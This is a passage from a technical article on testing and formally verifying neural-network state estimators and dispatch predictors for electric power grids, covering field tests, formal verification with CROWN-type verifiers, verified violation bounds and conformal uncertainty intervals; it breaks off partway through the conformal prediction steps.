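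Real estimators also have errors well above their average. *A Multi-Stage Linear Programming Framework for Three-Phase State Estimation* (2026) compares a classical estimator's results for low-voltage grids with real meter readings. The mean error was 0.641 volts and 96% of the errors were below 1.632 volts, but the largest was 3.437 volts, more than five times the mean.

Buses near or beyond a limit are usually so rare in a test set that they barely affect the average error. Puech and colleagues tested their network's voltage predictions on grids with two components out of service. Of 17,424,000 bus voltages, only 121 were outside the permitted range of 0.9 to 1.1 per unit. The errors there stayed below 0.015, which is encouraging because such conditions were rare in the training data. But the average could not have revealed a problem at these buses, because an error of 0.1 at all 121 would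 have raised it by less than 0.000001. Even an error of 0.015 is enough to show a bus at 0.89 as 0.905, just inside the limit.

### Rare failures

Counting failures directly is better than averaging errors, but a finite test can miss a rare failure altogether. Suppose an estimator fails on a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

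(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives

p ≈ 3.00 / n

Finding no failures in 5,000 test samples is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.06%. At one estimate a minute, or 525,600 a year, that rate would produce about 315 bad estimates a year. A single failure in the 5,000 samples would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/5,000, or 0.09%.

The same arithmetic applies to running time. An operator needs about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the kind of figure safety standards attach to integrity levels. A hundred control rooms could collect those hours in about four months, provided they all ran the same estimator on comparable grids.

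These figures assume independent trials, but consecutive snapshots of a grid are not independent. Five thousand snapshots taken a minute apart cover three and a half days, and may include only one spell of weather and one network layout. A fault such as a misreported switch spoils every estimate until somebody corrects it. If each failure affects a whole day, four days without a failure count as only four trials, and the exact formula then allows a failure on up to 53% of days.

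A large test set can also mislead when the claim is about a rare condition. Even if an estimator had flagged all 121 out-of-range voltages in a test like that of Puech and colleagues, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3/121, or about 2.5%. The other 17 million buses do not affect this bound. It would be weaker if several of the 121 voltages came from the same snapshot, since neighbouring voltages tend to fall together.

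Developers can learn more from a test by deliberately generating difficult cases. Stiasny and colleagues recommend concentrating samples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable operation, because testing every combination of inputs is impractical. With ten inputs divided into ten levels each, an exhaustive test needs 10 billion runs. If one scan in 1,000 is close to a limit, and an estimator handles 3,000 independent near-limit cases without a miss, its miss rate there is below 0.1% and its overall rate is below one in a million. But the test does not check how often near-limit scans occur or whether the simulated cases resemble real ones, and the overall rate depends on both.

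### From the simulator to the field

Most published tests use the same simulator to generate the training and test data, so even new test cases share the training data's assumptions about customers, meters and line constants. *Application of Synthetically Trained Neural State Estimation to Real-World Distribution Grids* (Oberließen, 2025), a doctoral thesis at TU Dortmund, measured what happens when those assumptions no longer hold.

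The grid is a real 20-kilovolt network in a mainly residential area, with meters at 19 of its 48 nodes. The operator's records gave the number and total power of the solar plants and heating systems at each node, but little about individual systems. Oberließen filled the gaps with general statistics, for example by drawing household consumption from a normal distribution with a mean of 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year and the tilt of the solar panels from another normal distribution. A simulator then produced a year of complete grid states, and a neural network was trained on them.

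Nobody knows the true voltage at an unmetered node, so Oberließen hid the reading from one metered node at a time. Oberließen trained the neural network on simulated data as if that node had no meter, used it to estimate the node's voltage from the other real meters, and compared the estimate with the hidden reading. The table shows how often the neural network and WLS had errors below 0.5% of nominal voltage, the stricter of two criteria.

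| Test data | Neural network | WLS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no meter noise | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated, with meter noise | 100% | 94% |
| Field readings | About 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Field readings with extra noise | Over 90% | Over 90% |

On noisy simulated readings, the neural network's mean error was 70% lower than that of weighted least squares (WLS), but in the field WLS did slightly better. The success rate also varied by location, from close to 100% at about half of the nodes to about 70% at the worst.

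Oberließen then repeated the procedure 20 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training samples. The resulting networks performed almost equally well on simulated data but differently in the field. At some nodes, one network's mean error was nearly twice another's, and success rates differed by almost 30 percentage points. Choosing among these networks by their simulated scores would in effect be random.

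Some of the apparent error may come from the meters, whose rated accuracy of 1% is looser than the 0.5% criterion they are used to check. At one node with a poor score, the meter showed a higher voltage than its neighbours even though all of them were drawing power, which should make the voltage fall along the line. The network's estimate was more plausible than the reading, and Oberließen suspects that the records list the wrong transformer ratio.

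The test was also easier than it looks, because node voltages stayed close to the substation voltage. For 90% of the readings, the voltage at a node was between 0.40% below and 1.36% above the voltage at the substation. Adding 0.48% to the substation voltage would therefore estimate those readings to within 0.9%. No voltage left the permitted range of 0.9 to 1.1 during the year, so the field data cannot show whether the neural network would detect a violation. In simulation, the neural network's greatest advantage over WLS was in estimating line loading. With noisy readings, it met the strict criterion every time, while WLS met it only 37.5% of the time. The field data could not confirm this advantage because the grid had no suitable current measurements.

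The thesis suggests that a network trained on a rough simulation of a real grid can give usable voltage estimates on that grid, but its score in simulation predicts neither its accuracy in the field nor whether it will outperform the classical method there. Moshtagh and colleagues similarly found a twentyfold difference between simulated and field angle errors on a US transmission system.

### When the network changes

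Even a field test describes the grid as it was during the test. Customers install new equipment, and operators open and close switches.

Oberließen simulated the first kind of change by doubling either every household's consumption or the output of every solar plant. The network's errors grew, most of all in the snapshots with the most extreme voltages. It tended to overestimate voltages in the solar case and underestimate them in the high-load case. Such errors cause false alarms rather than missed violations, but the design does not guarantee that errors will go in this direction. Further training on extreme cases alone cut the error on them by at least 90% but spoiled the network's performance on ordinary ones. Mixing as few as two extreme cases into each batch of 32 gave most of the benefit with little loss of accuracy on ordinary cases.

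Switching can reduce accuracy more, because it immediately changes the relation between readings and state. Jolotia and Pareek report results for TAPINE, a neural estimator designed to adapt to different network layouts. Its developers trained it on 11 layouts of a feeder, each one pair of switch operations away from the original. Its voltage error was 19 times as large on 20 layouts with two pairs, and 35 times as large on 25 layouts with three pairs. The error fell only after retraining on each new set. The estimator was therefore "topology-adaptive" within the range of its training layouts but little beyond it. Because the starting error was small, the ratios do not show whether the larger errors would matter to an operator.

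Jolotia and Pareek's own method, which uses a table of past snapshots instead of retraining, had a voltage error of 0.0036% to 0.0042% on all three sets and beat the retrained TAPINE on the two harder ones. But it received 500 past snapshots from each new layout. At one snapshot a minute, a control room would need more than eight hours after a switching operation to collect that many, unless it simulated them.

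*Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (Elsherif, Azimian and Pal, 2026) describes a way to prepare for that delay. The test system is a simulated 240-node feeder network with nine switches and 84 possible layouts. It has eight synchronised meters, whereas a conventional linear estimator would need 113. A neural network identifies the current layout from the meter readings. When the layout changes, the software continues training the estimator on 3,600 stored simulations of the new layout.

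Without adaptation, the mean voltage error rose from 0.015% to between 0.072% and 0.090% after switching. With adaptation, it was 0.025% to 0.027%. Adaptation took less than a minute of extra training, compared with 15 to 25 minutes for training from scratch. The average error is small even without adaptation, so on this system the case for adaptation depends on the errors at individual buses and in line flows.

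The scheme has two weak points. The layout network was more than 99.9% accurate, but an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 1.4 wrong layouts a day at one check a minute. Each would start training the estimator for a grid that does not exist. Adaptation also changes the estimator's weights, so 300,000 clean hours with the old weights would not be direct evidence about the new ones.

Designs that keep using the physical model during operation avoid much of this. The generative estimator in *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* learns only how customers' loads vary and takes the network equations as a separate input. It worked on seven reconfigured layouts without retraining and outperformed supervised estimators that had been retrained for them. An older design, in *Data-Driven Learning-Based Optimization for Distribution System State Estimation* (2018), uses a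 neural network only to choose a starting point for the Gauss–Newton solver. After severe reconfiguration, starting from equal voltages worked better than starting from the neural network's guess. But the solver still used the correct equations, so a poor guess did not itself become the estimate. Both designs still need the correct new layout.

### When operators act on the estimate

In all of the tests so far, the estimator's output has no effect on the next set of readings, although it does in service. Oberließen lists the actions that an estimate can trigger on a distribution grid, including changing a transformer's voltage setting, switching lines and limiting customers' loads. Each of these actions changes the conditions under which the estimator works.

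This can go wrong in the two-line substation, where only line A has a meter, line B is rated at 80 units, and the estimator has learned that B carries 0.8 times as much as A. Suppose the estimate is exactly right at first. An automatic scheme then transfers customers from A to B because the estimate shows spare capacity on B.

| | Load on A (metered) | True load on B | Estimated load on B |
|---|---|---|---|
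| At the start | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| After transferring 20 units | 30 | 60 | 24 |
| After transferring 25 more | 5 | 85 | 4 |

Every transfer lowers the reading on A, so the estimate for B falls as its true load rises. After the second transfer, B is 6% over its rating, but the screen shows it at 5%. A test on historical data would not have revealed this error, because nobody was moving load based on the estimate when those data were recorded.

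Successful intervention also leaves few overloads in the records. If operators act whenever a line approaches its limit, a model later trained on those records learns that readings of heavy load are followed by moderate flows. That pattern holds only while operators keep intervening.

Engineers can test for such effects with a closed-loop simulation. They pass each estimate to the operating rule, apply the resulting action to the simulated grid, calculate the new readings and repeat. They should record what happens to the grid, because the estimator's error at the first step may be zero, as it was here.

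### The case for simple regression

Jacquod, Pagnier and Gauthier (2026) are more optimistic about what data can do. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* addresses the common problem of a control room losing contact with some substations and having to infer their loads. They use ridge regression to predict the missing loads from those still reported, then calculate the line flows with an ordinary power-flow solver.

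Their main argument is that an error in the load at a bus spreads across its lines. If the inferred load is wrong by Δp, the errors in the line flows must add up to Δp. For a bus with c lines, the error on each is Δp/c if it divides evenly, or about Δp/√c if the line errors are independent. With four lines, a 40-megawatt load error becomes 10 megawatts on each line in the first case and about 20 in the second. This fits the earlier finding that an error starting in a power value harms the flows less than one starting in an angle.

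The test used readings from every substation in the Swiss transmission grid for January and July 2015. For the five largest loads, the typical error was about a quarter of the load's standard deviation. The resulting flow errors rarely exceeded 10% and were not systematically larger on heavily loaded lines. This is a strong result for a method that trains in seconds and has coefficients an engineer can read.

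The argument works best in a meshed grid, where an error spreads over several lines. At the end of a radial feeder, c is 1 and the whole error appears in the flow on the only line. Further up the feeder, errors accumulate. If a line supplies ten loads of 10 megawatts and the method underestimates each by 2 megawatts, the flow error is 20 megawatts, or 20%, the same percentage as for each load. If the 2-megawatt errors are instead independent, the flow error is only about 6 megawatts. The benefit therefore depends on errors partly cancelling, but a heatwave or a new type of appliance pushes many loads in the same direction.

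The √c rule is an approximation, not a bound. The balance at a bus restricts only the sum of the errors on its lines, so errors of +30 and −30 megawatts on two lines can cancel at a bus whose load is estimated exactly.

The evidence also has limits. On synthetic data, the regression's error was below 5% of the standard deviation for the Swiss grid, and below one part in ten million for the Spanish and German grids. The Spanish and German errors are so small that the missing loads must have been almost exact linear combinations of the others, which real customers' loads are not. On the real Swiss data the error was 25%, although Jacquod and colleagues attribute this to noise and a much smaller training set and expect it to fall with more data. They randomly assigned 80% of the hourly synthetic samples to training and 20% to testing, so about 96% of the test hours had an adjacent hour in the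 training set. On the synthetic Swiss grid, which has 163 loads, the method failed when about a dozen were missing.

Prediction failed for generators. When the largest generator was removed from the German data, the prediction was barely better than a guess. One reason given is that grid operators change the output of power plants to prevent congestion, which is another example of the feedback problem. Generators usually have more secure communication links, so this failure matters less in practice.

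Simple regression is a reasonable choice where the grid is meshed, the layout is known, the generators are reporting, only a few loads are missing and customers behave much as before. Jacquod and colleagues suggest running it alongside other methods. If an operator assumes flow errors of at most 10%, a line displayed at 92% of its limit needs attention, since its true loading could be slightly over 100%.

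### Measures closer to safety

Reporting the tail of the error distribution is an easy improvement on reporting the mean. *Coupling Scenario-Based Grid Simulations with State Estimation* (2026), a study of German low-voltage networks, uses targets from the VDE FNN, a forum of the German electrical engineering association. At the 99th percentile, the voltage error should be at most 2%, and the current error should be at most 10% on lines loaded above 20%. Leaving out lightly loaded lines is reasonable because large percentage errors there are usually harmless.

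A percentile pooled over the whole grid can still hide poor accuracy at one location. On a grid with 150 buses, an estimator that is always wrong at one bus is wrong in 0.7% of cases and can meet a 99th-percentile target. Calculating the percentile for each bus and reporting the worst avoids this. In Oberließen's field test, the success rate was 90% using the pooled percentile and 70% using the worst bus.

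Operators care most about missed violations, so a useful measure is recall, the share of true violations that the software flags. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (Caetano, Maciel and Gupta, 2026) reports recall above 98% for voltage violations on grids of up to 1,354 buses, with up to three components out of service and no retraining. Its model calculates voltages from known injections, which is easier than estimating them from sparse meters, but recall suits both tasks. At 98% recall, the software still misses one violation in 50. Test results should also give the false-alarm rate, because software that always raises the alarm has perfect recall, and the number of true violations in the test, because n in the 3/n rule counts only those.

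An operator can sometimes establish that every voltage is within limits without estimating each one. Chen and Roald (2026), in *Real-time Assessment of Distribution Grid Security through Adaptive Smart Meter Measurements*, assume that each load is unknown but lies within a stated range, and that only a few smart meters can report in real time. For each node, an optimiser finds the lowest and highest voltages compatible with the load ranges and the meter readings. If all of these are within limits, the grid is secure whatever the actual loads are. If not, the software changes which meters report, keeping those that narrow the voltage ranges most. On a 123-node test feeder, the method consistently found the nodes with the highest and lowest voltages as the load changed.

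The certificate holds only if the load ranges are right. It also uses simplified linear flow equations, so it is not a proof about the full nonlinear grid. But its failures are more useful than those of a point estimate. Chen and Roald note that a similar method could cover currents. In the two-line substation, such a method would not certify line B if the line's range included 95 units, whereas the learned estimator displayed 40.

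The most direct measure is the consequences of the decision based on the estimate. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) does something similar for neural networks that choose the output of power plants. It runs each network's choices through a full power-flow calculation and records the percentage by which each line exceeds its limit. For a state estimator, engineers would apply the operating rule to the estimate, carry out the resulting action on the simulated true state, and add up the overloads, disconnected customers and needless interventions.

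Suppose a grid has ten violations a year. One estimator misses three of them and causes 20 needless interventions, while a more cautious one misses none and causes 400. If a missed violation does as much harm as 500 needless interventions, the cautious estimator does less harm overall, equivalent to 400 needless interventions rather than 1,520. If a missed violation does less harm than about 127 needless interventions, the first estimator is better. The operator has to choose and justify this ratio before the test, because no accuracy score includes it.

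## Formal verification: proving limits over a range of inputs

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, whereas any test set is finite. An engineer supplies a trained network f, a set X of possible inputs and a requirement on the output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that f(x) meets the requirement for every x in X.

The verifier may prove that the network meets the requirement for every input in X, find a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer. A counterexample is an input in X for which the network breaks the requirement, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

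In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believe was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe on test systems of 9, 14 and 162 buses. A state estimator outputs numbers rather than a class, so the requirement to verify is usually a limit on a voltage, a flow or an error.

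### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes one meter reading x, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and returns the voltage rise at some bus as a percentage of nominal. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of unit, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero:

f(x) = max(x + 0.5, 0) − max(x, 0)

The requirement is f(x) ≤ 0.6. Trying x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. All five values meet the requirement, but the readings in between are untested.

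The crudest way to get a proof is to bound each unit separately. The first unit's output is at most 1.5 and the second's is at least 0, so f(x) ≤ 1.5. This bound is true but too weak to be useful. The first unit outputs 1.5 only when x = 1, but the second outputs 0 only when x ≤ 0, so no reading produces both.

### The exact method

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the question into an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Take a ReLU with input z and output y, and suppose that z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The unit is equivalent to

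y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≤ ua, with a = 0 or 1

When a = 1, the first and third conditions force y = z. When a = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0. A solver then looks for the largest f(x) that these conditions allow.

The network's two units can each be on or off, which gives four combinations. With both units off, f is 0. With only the first on, x lies between −0.5 and 0 and f is x + 0.5, which is at most 0.5. With both on, f is exactly 0.5. The second unit cannot be on alone, because x would have to be both below −0.5 and above 0. The maximum is therefore 0.5, which proves the requirement.

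There are up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 units. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with n.

Many units don't need a binary variable because they stay on (l ≥ 0) or off (u ≤ 0) throughout X. Tjeng and colleagues could verify image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs because they allowed only small changes to each image, which left most units fixed. When they calculated l and u over all possible images instead, the average solving time on one network rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds. An operator who wants a proof over a wide range of grid conditions has the same problem.

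### Linear bound propagation

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, give up exactness for speed. Their method, CROWN, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

az ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any slope a from 0 to 1 is valid. CROWN uses a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which keeps the lower line as close to the ReLU as possible.

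The method then works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. The last substitution leaves a linear function of the inputs that is never below f. A simple formula gives the maximum of a linear function over a box of inputs, so no solver is needed.

In the example, the first unit has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so its output is at most 0.75(x + 1). The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at least x. Together,

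f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − x = 0.75 − 0.25x

The right-hand side is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1. This bound is tighter than 1.5 because both lines now refer to the same x. A later version, α-CROWN, also searches for the best slopes. With a = 0.75 for the second unit, the x terms cancel, leaving f(x) ≤ 0.75. This is the tightest bound these lines can give, but it does not prove that f(x) ≤ 0.6.

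CROWN is fast, though. Its running time grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n units, and in 2018 it could bound the outputs of a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

### Branch and bound

The remaining gap comes from the units that could be on or off, so the next step is to split the problem at one of them. In the example, we can split at the second unit. If x ≥ 0, both units are on and f is exactly 0.5. If x < 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first has l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. The first unit's upper line is now 0.5(x + 1), which is at most 0.5. Both halves satisfy f(x) ≤ 0.5, so one split completes the proof.

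*Beta-CROWN* (2021) does this for large networks. It adds the conditions z ≥ 0 and z < 0 to the bound calculation through adjustable multipliers, so it can handle the splits without a slow linear-programming solver. Given enough time, it determines whether each limit holds, and the bounds it has found are valid even if it is stopped early. An extension, GenBaB, can also split at other nonlinear functions, such as the squares and products in the power-flow equations.

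### What current verifiers can do

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools in the field's annual competition. The best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, is built from the methods above. Progress has been fast. The original verification runs on a standard set of 186 questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 units each, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question.

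Another set comes from power systems. Its networks predict economical generator settings, and extra layers calculate how far each prediction violates the power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltages. The winning tool proved 62 of the requirements and refuted 6, settling 98.6% of the set. This is a strong result for the tool, but it is weak evidence about the networks because the set's designers had adjusted the input ranges and permitted violations by checking whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample.

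Verification tools still fail on harder networks. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 verification queries about six image classifiers, even though the classifiers were trained to be easy to verify and each query was allowed 1,000 seconds.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded floating-point arithmetic, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software. An engineer can leave a margin for rounding and run two independently written verifiers. Ladner and colleagues ultimately want every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

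### Verified limits for a dispatch predictor

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete application of formal verification to large grids. Optimal power flow means choosing generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking any limit. The paper's networks predict the solution from the active and reactive load at every load bus. Unlike a state estimator, this kind of dispatch predictor receives complete, noise-free inputs and recommends an operating point. The verifier checks whether that point respects the limits.

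They compared two designs. A "power network" predicts only the generators' outputs and voltages, and an ordinary power-flow solver then computes the rest of the state. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, as a state estimator does. Line currents and power injections can then be calculated from those voltages using algebra that a verifier can handle.

Voltages and currents are complex numbers, with real and imaginary parts r and s, and their magnitude √(r² + s²) does not suit a fast linear method. For training, Giraud and colleagues enclose it between simpler expressions:

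max(|r|, |s|, (|r| + |s|)/√2) ≤ √(r² + s²) ≤ max(|r|, |s|) + (√2 − 1) min(|r|, |s|)

For r = 4 and s = 3, the true magnitude is 5 and the bounds are 4.95 and 5.24. Over all values of r and s, each bound is off by at most about 8%.

Power is a sum of products of voltage and current components. The verification bounds each product with McCormick relaxations, which are planes above and below the product, set by the range of each factor. If a voltage component lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current component between 0 and 1, then at the midpoint the true product is 0.5 and the planes give 0.45 and 0.55. The gap on each side is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges, so tighter limits on voltage and current also tighten the limits on power.

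For the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, the loss therefore contains only ordinary prediction errors and penalties for violations on the training cases. After that, CROWN calculates an upper bound on the worst violation over the whole input range, and training minimises that bound too. The bound covers only voltages and line currents at first, and generator power is added after pass 300. The software recalculates the relaxations every 50 passes. Halfway through training, it sets half the weights to zero, which makes the network easier to bound.

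After training, the researchers apply the full α,β-CROWN verifier to the original nonlinear equations. It can only answer yes-or-no questions, so they find the worst violation by binary search. Suppose the search starts between 0 and 8:

1. The verifier proves that the violation never exceeds 4, so the upper end becomes 4.
2. It runs out of time on 2, so the search moves on to values between 2 and 4 without having learned whether 2 would hold.
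3. It proves 3, and the total time runs out. The result is 3.

The true worst violation is at most 3, but it could be 0.5. Each search had a time limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller systems and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

The systems had 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Each network was tested on 5,000 samples, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The verifier covered the whole continuous range between those limits. The table gives the largest violations for the voltage networks, in per unit. "Ordinary" means trained without the worst-case bound, and "informed" means trained with it.

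| Buses and quantity | Test maximum, ordinary | Test maximum, informed | Verified bound, ordinary | Verified bound, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57, voltage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118, voltage | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300, voltage | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793, voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| 57, generator active power | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118, generator active power | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
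| 300, generator active power | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793, generator active power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The verified bounds on line-flow violations also fell. On the 57-bus system, the bound fell from 10.96 to zero, so no combination of loads in the range makes the network predict an overloaded line. On the other three systems, it fell by factors of 7 to 18.

The true worst violation lies between the test maximum and the verified bound. For generator power on the 118-bus system, that range is 1.21 to 70.98 for the ordinary network and 1.48 to 2.32 for the informed one. Training clearly made the network much easier to bound, but these figures do not show whether it lowered the true worst violation. The test maximum rose in half the rows. Giraud and colleagues take the tighter bounds and the small loss of accuracy as a sign that the network has learned the feasible operating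 points more precisely. That may be right, but the evidence is also consistent with a network that has only become easier to bound.

The largest bounds are implausible as descriptions of the networks' behavior. On the usual 100 MVA base, 3,820 per unit is 382,000 megawatts from one generator, while the whole system's nominal load is 13,218 megawatts. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose relaxations and to searches that ran out of time.

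Even the improved bounds are too loose to be useful in practice for most quantities. If the lower voltage limit is 0.9, a violation of 0.35 would mean a voltage of 0.55. Giraud and colleagues accept that this bound may have to shrink before widespread use. Loose bounds on generator settings matter less, because an operator can cap the settings at the machine's limits, whereas line flows and most voltages follow from the physics.

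The power networks' violations fell nearly to zero as the input range narrowed toward 80% load. The voltage networks still had significant violations even in very small ranges, which Giraud and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear steps between voltages and power. Running a network once at exactly 80% load, where the range is a single point, gives the true violation, and any amount by which the bound exceeds it is looseness in the bound.

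The power networks had better bounds on the quantities the verifier could analyze. After informed training, no generator voltage could violate its limit by more than 0.10 per unit, and the bounds on active-power violations fell by 45% to 89%. But an iterative solver computes the line flows, and the verifier cannot analyze it, so the verified bounds do not cover line violations. On the 300-bus test set, the informed power network led to a line violation of 1.77 per unit.

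The voltage networks have a different weakness. Their predicted voltages imply loads that do not quite match the real ones. For the informed networks, the average match per load was 98.4% for active power on the 57-bus system but only 84.9% on the 793-bus system. The proof that no line is overloaded therefore applies to the predicted state, which differs somewhat from the state the grid would settle into.

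The extra training cost is moderate. For the 793-bus voltage network, it increased the training time from about 20 hours to 28.

### A learned estimator with imperfect meters

Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues at Arizona State University (2024) verified a neural-network state estimator in *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-synchronized Distribution System State Estimation*. The network takes readings from micro-PMUs, which are phasor meters for distribution grids, and estimates the voltage at every node. There are far too few meters to make the grid observable, so the network also relies on past smart-meter data.

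They asked two questions about each operating condition in the test set. The first was how far the estimate can be from the true state x_ref if every reading may be wrong by up to α:

maximise |f(z) − x_ref| over all z within α of z_ref

where z_ref holds the error-free readings. The second was how large the meter errors must be before the estimate is wrong by more than a chosen amount β. They answered both with the exact mixed-integer method and set α to match meters accurate to 0.05%.

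Azimian and colleagues' smaller test case was a simulated 34-node feeder with three meters. They kept the neural network to two layers of 30 units by using batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the values passed between layers. Without it, they needed eight layers of 500 units for similar accuracy. A network of 4,000 units instead of 60 would have been much harder for the exact method to handle.

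At every node, the verified maximum error was larger than the largest error on the test set. At the most sensitive node, the readings would have to change by at least 0.82%, about 16 times the meters' tolerance, to produce a 1% error in the phase A voltage estimate. At 10 of the 30 nodes, the solver found no change that would produce a 1% error.

The second case was a real feeder in an American city, with 766 rooftop solar installations and a single micro-PMU where the feeder leaves the substation. The network estimated voltages at 642 nodes on phase A. Again the verified error exceeded the test error at every node, by at least 0.00006 per unit. For 527 nodes, the solver found no change in the readings that would produce an error of 0.2%. For the other 115, the readings had to change by at least 5.4%, or 108 times the tolerance.

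These bounds have an advantage over testing with random noise because the proof covers the worst combination of meter errors within the tolerance, whatever their distribution. Small non-Gaussian errors can pass bad-data checks, and a network trained on Gaussian noise might handle them badly.

Azimian and colleagues conclude that the estimation error on the real feeder will always be below 0.2%, but their proof covers only a small box of readings around each sampled condition. Suppose there are four readings and each can vary by 20% either way. A box of ±0.05% then spans 1/400 of each range, so 2,500 such boxes fill at most 2,500/400⁴ of the whole space, or about one part in ten million. Real readings move together and occupy much less than the whole space, so the practical coverage is better, but nobody has proved anything about the gaps between the boxes.

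The result for the 527 nodes is also less reassuring than it looks, because an estimate that hardly changes when the only meter's reading changes depends mostly on the training data.

### Choosing what to prove

The deeper difficulty is that a limit on error requires a reference state, x_ref, and where the sensors cannot determine the state, the same readings could have come from many true states. Azimian and colleagues use the state from the simulation that generated the readings. Giraud and colleagues could cover the whole input range because a limit on predicted voltage requires no reference state.

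In the two-line substation, a meter error of 0.05% on line A moves the estimate of 40 for line B by at most 0.02 units. Proving this establishes robustness, but the proof still holds when the vehicle chargers are running and the estimate is wrong by 55 units, because it bounds only how far the estimate can move from 40.

Engineers can state the requirement over states instead of readings:

|f(h(x) + e) − x| ≤ β for every state x in a set S and every meter error e within tolerance

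The reference answer for each state is now the state itself. The competition's power-system questions already attach network equations to a neural network's output, and a verifier could in principle handle the measurement equations h at the input similarly.

This version shows the effect of the unobservable region. If S contains the states both with and without the chargers, no estimator can meet the requirement with β below 27.5, the limit derived earlier for that pair. If engineers restrict S to the historical pattern, with the load on B within 9 units of 0.8 times the load on A, the same estimator meets the requirement with β just over 9. But S then excludes the state with the chargers, so the proof does not cover it.

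So the choice of S is a safety decision and needs its own evidence. Historical data can support it only while customers behave as before. A fuse that disconnects line B at 100 units is better evidence for an upper limit, because it works whatever customers do. Connection agreements for large loads can also help.

The input range can also be too wide. Giraud and colleagues generated test loads that tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, but their verifier let each load vary separately. It therefore had to cover cases in which neighbouring towns have loads at opposite ends of the range. Such cases may be very unlikely, and they may account for part of the gap between the test maxima and the bounds. The exact method accepts any range defined by linear constraints, so engineers could add conditions such as "the total load is between 65% and 95% of nominal" if they can justify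 them.

The requirement also includes the network equations, which the verifier does not check. A proved limit on a line's flow can therefore fail on the real grid if the database holds an outdated reactance. Switching also changes the equations. The 240-node feeder that Elsherif and colleagues simulated has 84 possible layouts, so its operator would need 84 proofs, or one proof that covers them all. Their estimator also retrains in under a minute after each switching operation. A proof applies to one fixed set of weights, and each search takes 100 to 300 seconds, so the new weights would go into service before the verifier finished.

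## Uncertainty bounds, run-time checks and fallback

Engineers finish proofs and tests before an estimator goes into service, so these cannot show whether the current estimate is inaccurate. To check estimates during operation, engineers can add a run-time safety layer. On every scan, this software attaches an uncertainty interval to the estimate and checks for signs of trouble. If it finds any, it switches to a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious estimator or operating rule.

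The two-line substation is a hard test case. When line A's meter reads 50, the learned estimator returns 40 for the unmetered line B, whether B actually carries 40 or the vehicle chargers are running and it carries 95.

### An interval from past errors

Split conformal prediction turns an estimator's past errors into an interval. It needs calibration cases that were not used in training and whose true values are known. For line B, suppose these come from customers' smart meters, which report a day late.

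1. Run the estimator on n calibration cases and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose α, the acceptable share of misses, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Report the estimate plus or minus that error.

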